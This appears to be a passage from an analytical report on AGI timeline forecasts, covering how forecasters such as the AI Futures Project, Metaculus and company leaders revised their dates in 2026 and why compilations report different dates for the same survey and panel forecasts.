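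In the follow-up episode from 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin begins by calling the first episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Over the winter, programmers had discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial projects by itself. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved the problems that were supposed to prevent this; larger and better-trained models just made fewer mistakes at each step.

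Wiblin also withdrew much of his argument about thinking time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that having AI complete a set of software tasks cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks became longer. Thinking time had grown mainly because people were giving models bigger tasks. This was one analysis of one set of tasks, but it weakens what had been a leading reason for later dates.

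He estimated that his forecast had moved about one year earlier during 2026. This is close to the change on Metaculus, where the median moved 13 months earlier between January and July. He still thought AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remained poor at messy work such as running a café.

Measured capabilities changed more smoothly than opinions did. Wiblin's preferred indicator, an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 benchmarks, began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace into 2026, so the pessimism of late 2025 didn't follow a slowdown in the index. The pessimism may have reflected a reasonable worry about whether the pace could last, but forecasters who watched only this trend would have had little reason to change their dates.

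### The AI 2027 authors

The best-documented revisions by individuals come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasts have moved later and then earlier again, but the group has also changed the milestone it emphasises:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
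| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors expect it in 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. A superhuman AI researcher is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher standard than automating coding.

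Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept the scenario in 2027 because it was still his most likely single year. The team later added a note to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explaining that their medians were somewhat later than the year in the title.

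AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Longterm Wiki summarises a clarification from the group that *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* had compared the old most likely year with the new median when covering the change. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so the comparison exaggerated the shift.

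The April 2026 revision instead moved the forecast earlier. AI Futures Project attributed this largely to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length, in human working time, of software tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the task length he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that second change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

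In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had tried two new ways of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave results similar to the old method's, which made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that progress was about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put an automated coder in mid-2027.

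A much bigger change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

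Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the new estimate, gave February 2027. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Several of these methods depend on the same estimate of recent progress, so they are less independent than they might seem. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker at the lower end. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

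Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving forecasts earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting rapid internal progress. He quotes Eli Lifland as moving his median from about 2030 to 2027 after one report.

### Company leaders

Company leaders usually say how many years away they think AGI is, so readers have to convert their remarks into dates to compare them. Wiblin quotes Demis Hassabis as saying in early 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. His range narrowed, but its midpoint moved only from early 2029 to spring 2029, even though the wait fell from about four years to two and a half.

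Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, during a run of scientific results obtained with AI. A probability for a fixed date is easier to compare over time than a range of years. It should also fall as the deadline approaches without AGI, so an increase is stronger evidence that the forecaster has changed their mind than an equally large change in a predicted waiting time would be.

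### Superforecasters and the LEAP panel

The XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety have no known AGI forecasts made after January 2023, so their forecasts can't show whether forecasters of this kind have changed their dates since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, is the closest substitute. In its April–May 2026 wave, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) summarises LEAP's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than the XPT's 2060, but the difference does not measure a change of opinion, because the two panels had different members and definitions, and the XPT did not ask its members to assume that AGI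 would arrive.

The panel's short-range forecasts suggest how its dates might move next. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The length was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, whereas Wiblin puts the recent doubling time at four months for tasks completed with 50% success. The median expert also didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, although a seven-month doubling time would get it there in late 2027.

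The panel therefore expected the trend to slow considerably. If it doesn't, the experts will have to move their software forecasts earlier, and perhaps their AGI date too. Earlier software forecasts don't necessarily imply an earlier AGI date, since well-specified software work is one of the things AI does best.

### How a median can move when nobody changes their mind

New forecasters could account for much of the change on Metaculus. The October 2022 median of 2039 came from 314 forecasters. A later copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows a median of November 2031 from 1,421 forecasters.

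The original 314 forecasters' combined curve put the chance of AGI by late 2031 at roughly 33%. If none of them had changed their forecasts and the site simply averaged everyone's curves, the newcomers would have needed to put that chance at 55%, on average, to bring the overall probability to 50%. Newcomers who expected AGI moderately sooner could therefore have moved the median eight years earlier on their own. This doesn't show that they did, and many early forecasters surely revised their dates after ChatGPT.

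Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so people who don't return to the site lose influence even if their views haven't changed, and the median can move towards the forecasts of those who visit most often.

The researcher surveys draw a new sample for each round. Since 2023 they have sampled from a wider range of publication venues, and the response rate fell to 10% in 2024. Either change could have moved the forecast date earlier or later. Researchers at leading AI companies are underrepresented, and if they expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, the survey dates are later than those the field as a whole would give.

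Changing the question has the same effect. Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A series that starts with that question and continues with the harder one will contain a jump. In the summer of 2025, the two questions' medians were five years apart.

The AI Futures Project changed its question more subtly. Until August 2026 it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed that nobody would. The project then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A forecaster might be sure that AGI would arrive in 2028 if nobody intervened, but see a 60% chance that governments will delay it until 2035. Her median would be 2035 if the question allowed for the delay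 and 2028 if it didn't.

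## Why do compilations of the same forecasts give different dates?

Compilations can also report different dates for the same forecast at the same time. The table shows six forecasts as reported in four compilations. One of the compilations, *When do experts think human level AI will be created*, is a page on AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers. The dates are medians unless the table gives another probability.

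| Forecast | Source's own figure | Epoch AI | Our World in Data | 80,000 Hours | *When do experts think human level AI will be created* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2060 | 2059 | 2061 | – | 2059 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations | – | – | 2047; 25% by about 2032 | 2047, 2116 and 2073 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Varies by day | 2039 | 2040 | 2033; 25% by 2027 or 2029 | 2033 |
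| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 2041 | 2043 | – | 25% by about 2029 | 2041 |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | 2050 | 2052 | 2050 | – | 2050 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | – | 2040, later 2036 |

### A pooled curve or the middle expert

The 2022 survey has three dates mainly because there are two ways to find the middle of several hundred answers. Epoch AI used the pooled date, the year when the average of all respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. Our World in Data found each respondent's 50% date and reported the median.

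Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 40 and 45 years respectively, and each thinks the yearly chance is constant. The median of their dates is 40 years away. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance within about 25 years, by which time their individual forecasts have reached about 82%, 35% and 32%. This date is 15 years earlier because the one forecaster who expects AGI soon raises the average a lot in the early years.

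The gap between the median answer and the pooled date was only a year or two in the 2022 survey, but it was larger in 2023. In the raw 2023 answers published by Adamczewski, respondents asked to name a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median of 20 years away, while Grace and colleagues report a pooled date 17 years away. Among respondents asked to give probabilities for fixed years, the median answer reached 50% at 40 years, and the pooled date was 34 years away.

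The remaining difference, between 2059 and 2060, is probably due to rounding. Grace and colleagues give the 2022 forecast as 37 years, which, counted from the survey in summer 2022, leads to summer 2059. If the unrounded figure was a few months longer, the date would fall in 2060.

A pooled date can also describe almost nobody's opinion. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for the automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The published median of 2116 is a compromise between these two groups.

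### Eight forecasters, three medians

Samotsvety calculated its date of 2041 by averaging its eight members' median years. Two members expect AGI much later than the rest, in 2050 and 2060, which raises the average above the middle of the eight dates, 2038. Epoch AI's date of 2043 comes from its refitted curves.

The pooling rule is not the reason for the later date. Samotsvety also published its results under the rule that Epoch AI used, the geometric mean of odds, and they hardly differ from the plain averages:

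| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, plain average | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Samotsvety, geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Epoch AI, fitted curves and geometric mean of odds | 28% | 60% | 89% |

The fitted curves must account for most of the change. The two members who thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80% to 90%, and one of them gave it a 78% chance by 2100. A gamma curve cannot level off below 100%, which probably explains much of the rise to 89%.

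Atkinson, who did the refitting, called the two sets of results "pretty similar". The medians are similar, but the 90% date moved from 2164 to 2104.

*When do experts think human level AI will be created* uses the team's own figure of 2041, with a standard deviation of nine years. The nine years measure how much the eight members' medians differ, but a reader could easily take them to mean that AGI will probably arrive between 2032 and 2050. Each member was far less certain than that range suggests. For example, one with a median of 2039 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2120.

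### Which Cotra forecast?

Cotra's 2020 report has a headline median of 2050 for transformative AI (TAI), but the curve from her model gives a probability of about 46% that the necessary computation will be attainable by then. Hadshar's comparison table lists both the 50% and the 46% under 2050. Epoch AI used the curve, which reaches 50% in 2052. A team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave the model's date as about 2055 when it summarised the evidence that Karnofsky had used.

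The model's date also depends on who supplies the inputs. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation TAI needs but replaced some of her other inputs with the XPT superforecasters' predictions. This moved the median to about 2080.

Cotra later gave her own estimates of 2040 (in 2022) and 2036 (in 2023). A compilation that lists only "Cotra" and a year could be citing any of these forecasts, and a reader who finds 2052 in one place and 2036 in another may think the compilers disagree about what she said.

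### When the compiler looked, and at which probability

Compilations give different dates for the Metaculus forecast mainly because they copied its median at different times. Epoch AI copied it in October 2022 and Our World in Data in November, which is enough to explain why one lists 2039 and the other 2040. The median was moving quickly earlier that year, and one XPT team quoted it as 2042 in one answer and 2043 in another.

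Surveys have a different problem, because years can pass between the answers and their publication. The 2023 survey first appeared as a preprint and came out in a journal in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported then that researchers had released the survey "this month". By then the answers were two years old, and the organisers had already run another round. A compiler who dates the forecast to 2025 will put HLMI 22 years away instead of the respondents' 24.

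The choice of probability can make a bigger difference than either of these. 80,000 Hours mostly compares 25% dates, so it lists Samotsvety's forecast as about 2029 instead of the early 2040s. The review also gives two 25% dates for the XPT superforecasters, 2048 in its text and 2047 in its table.

Adamczewski suggests summarizing the survey with two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than a single year. The usual summary is a 50% chance by 2047. Both describe the data accurately, but his combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and it uses the median respondent's probabilities instead of averaging everyone's. His combined median is 2073, the third date that *When do experts think human level AI will be created* lists for the survey.

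### How much the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys ask about either all tasks or all occupations, and respondents either name years for fixed probabilities or give probabilities for fixed years. Zhang's 2019 survey also had some people name years and others give probabilities.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Naming years, tasks only | Giving probabilities, tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
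| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 2054 | 2068 |
| Zhang, 2019 | 2060 | – | 2050 | 2070 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | – | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 2040 | 2057 |

The last two dates for 2023 come from adding the waits of 17 and 34 years to the year of the survey. Our World in Data read 2054 and 2068 off a chart, so those dates are approximate. Grace and colleagues give 2136 instead of 2138 for occupations in 2016.

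Asking respondents for probabilities instead of years makes the forecast date 14 to 20 years later. The effect also appears in the raw answers from 2023, when the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 30%. Neither group's answer is obviously right. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and it would have been different if the organisers had split the respondents unequally.

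Surveys that ask for forecasts in different ways are harder to compare than they look on a chart. Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey had a median of 2068, not much later than the other two surveys that Our World in Data plotted. But all of his respondents named years, which tends to produce earlier dates than giving probabilities does. If half of them had given probabilities instead, his median would probably have been even later.

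The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. One possible reason, which Grace and colleagues mention, is that the occupation question came last in a series. Respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for all jobs.

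A compiler can therefore change the result a lot by choosing which question to report. Adamczewski found evidence that people have reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. He favours combining the two, partly because separate results are easier to interpret selectively. Combining them makes sense if the two questions describe the same event in different words, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either.

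The 2023 survey's organisers also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a third estimate, with a median of 19 years, or 2042. The same survey therefore supports estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years.

Professional forecasters' answers also differ between surveys. The XPT superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060, but in a questionnaire after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar notes that the questionnaire's definition required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change, which is harder to meet than the tournament's list of tests. The questionnaire also offered no reward for accuracy and included no team discussion.

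People also seem more willing to agree with a statement about AGI than to put a high probability on it, so a different definition cannot explain everything. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly account for these differences.

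### Forecasts that share their inputs

Several rows in a typical compilation depend on the same few pieces of work. For example, Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts both draw on Cotra's model, and Karnofsky's also draws on surveys of researchers and Davidson's semi-informative priors.

The forecasting groups read the same material. Some Samotsvety members gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors. One XPT team cited Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and suggested it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for so long. Many Metaculus users presumably read these sources too.

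Sometimes the same person contributes to more than one forecast, as Eli Lifland did with Samotsvety's 2023 forecast and *AI 2027*. The people who compile forecasts also know the people who make them. Epoch AI thanks Misha Yagudin, also a Samotsvety contributor, and Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the AI Impacts survey, for comments on its review. Giattino, who calculated the individual dates for Our World in Data, co-authored Zhang's survey. Such overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it makes agreement between the sources less surprising.

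Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. Suppose you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 4, and five forecasters then tell you they expect it by 2040. If a forecaster with good independent evidence is twice as likely to say this if AGI will arrive by then than if it won't, each such forecast doubles your odds.

| What the five forecasters relied on | Odds multiplied by | Your new probability |
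|---|---|---|
| Five separate bodies of evidence | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 89% |
| One shared report, plus a little evidence each | 2 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 5 | 55% |
| One shared report and nothing else | 2 | 33% |

In the last case, the other four forecasters tell you nothing you didn't learn from the first. Real forecasters are probably closest to the middle case, since they read the same reports but also follow the technology themselves.

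Counting the same forecast more than once also shifts the average. If one forecast puts AGI in 2040 and another in 2060, the average is 2050. If the first appears three times under different names, the average becomes 2045 without any new evidence.

Forecasters who read the same sources don't always agree. The XPT team that cited Metaculus thought Metaculus forecasters were underestimating how hard it would be to build a general system, so it started from their date and moved later. It is also hard to tell from the numbers alone whether one forecast influenced another. One Samotsvety member gave AGI a 23% chance by 2030, 44% by 2050 and 67% by 2100, with a median of 2060. Epoch AI's curve for Karnofsky has 24%, 44% and 67%, with the same median, and the published figures can't show whether this is a coincidence.

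Epoch AI points out that how much Cotra's 2022 update should change a reader's mind depends on how much the reader already trusted her model and whether they had already taken into account the developments that led her to update. Someone who had been following AI closely might have little reason to change their forecast.

### When compilers copy from compilers

Samotsvety's forecast shows how a number can pass through several compilations. The team itself gave a 31% probability of AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours gives about 28%. That matches Epoch AI's refitted figure, so it almost certainly came from Epoch AI's review or from Atkinson's comment about the refitting. The 25% date of about 2029 is based on that 28%, so it is three steps removed from the eight forecasters, none of whom gave a 25% date.

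The extra steps introduced little error here. A straight line between the team's own figures, 10% by 2026 and 31% by 2030, reaches 25% just before 2029.

Longterm Wiki links to the 80,000 Hours review, which gives 2029 from Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, and to AIMultiple's page, which gives the team's median of 2041 but misdates the forecast to January 2026. A reader who follows both links could wrongly conclude that the team moved its date 12 years later between 2023 and 2026. Both numbers come from the same meeting.

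Metaculus forecasts reach readers by even more routes. Longterm Wiki links to Metaculus directly and also to 80,000 Hours and AIMultiple, which both report its forecasts. *When do experts think human level AI will be created* lists Metaculus and, separately, a website that combines several forecasting platforms. Metaculus is probably one of those platforms, so the second item would partly repeat the first.

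### Are these differences too small to matter?

A difference of a few years may be trivial compared with the uncertainty in each forecast. In Epoch AI's table, the 2022 survey has a 10% date of 2029 and a 90% date of 2148, so the two years between 2059 and 2061 are less than 2% of that range.

Differences of this size are too small to justify changing a plan. The survey's curve rises from 40% in 2050 to 50% in 2059, or about one percentage point a year, so a two-year difference in the median corresponds to roughly two percentage points of probability. The two-year difference between Samotsvety's own median and the refitted one corresponds to about three.

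Differences in question wording affect forecasts too much to dismiss. The pooled forecast gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the chance for every occupation didn't reach 20% until 2051, so the forecasts for two questions that sound almost the same differ by more than 30 points in 2047. Asking for probabilities instead of years changed the median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years by 20 points.

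Forecasters can do little to narrow the wide range within each forecast. Compilers should still state the milestone, the probability, the date of the forecast and the method of pooling, all of which are easy to report.

Small differences also matter for measuring change. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier according to Grace and colleagues' figures, two years earlier with Epoch AI's date for 2022, and not at all with Our World in Data's date for 2022.
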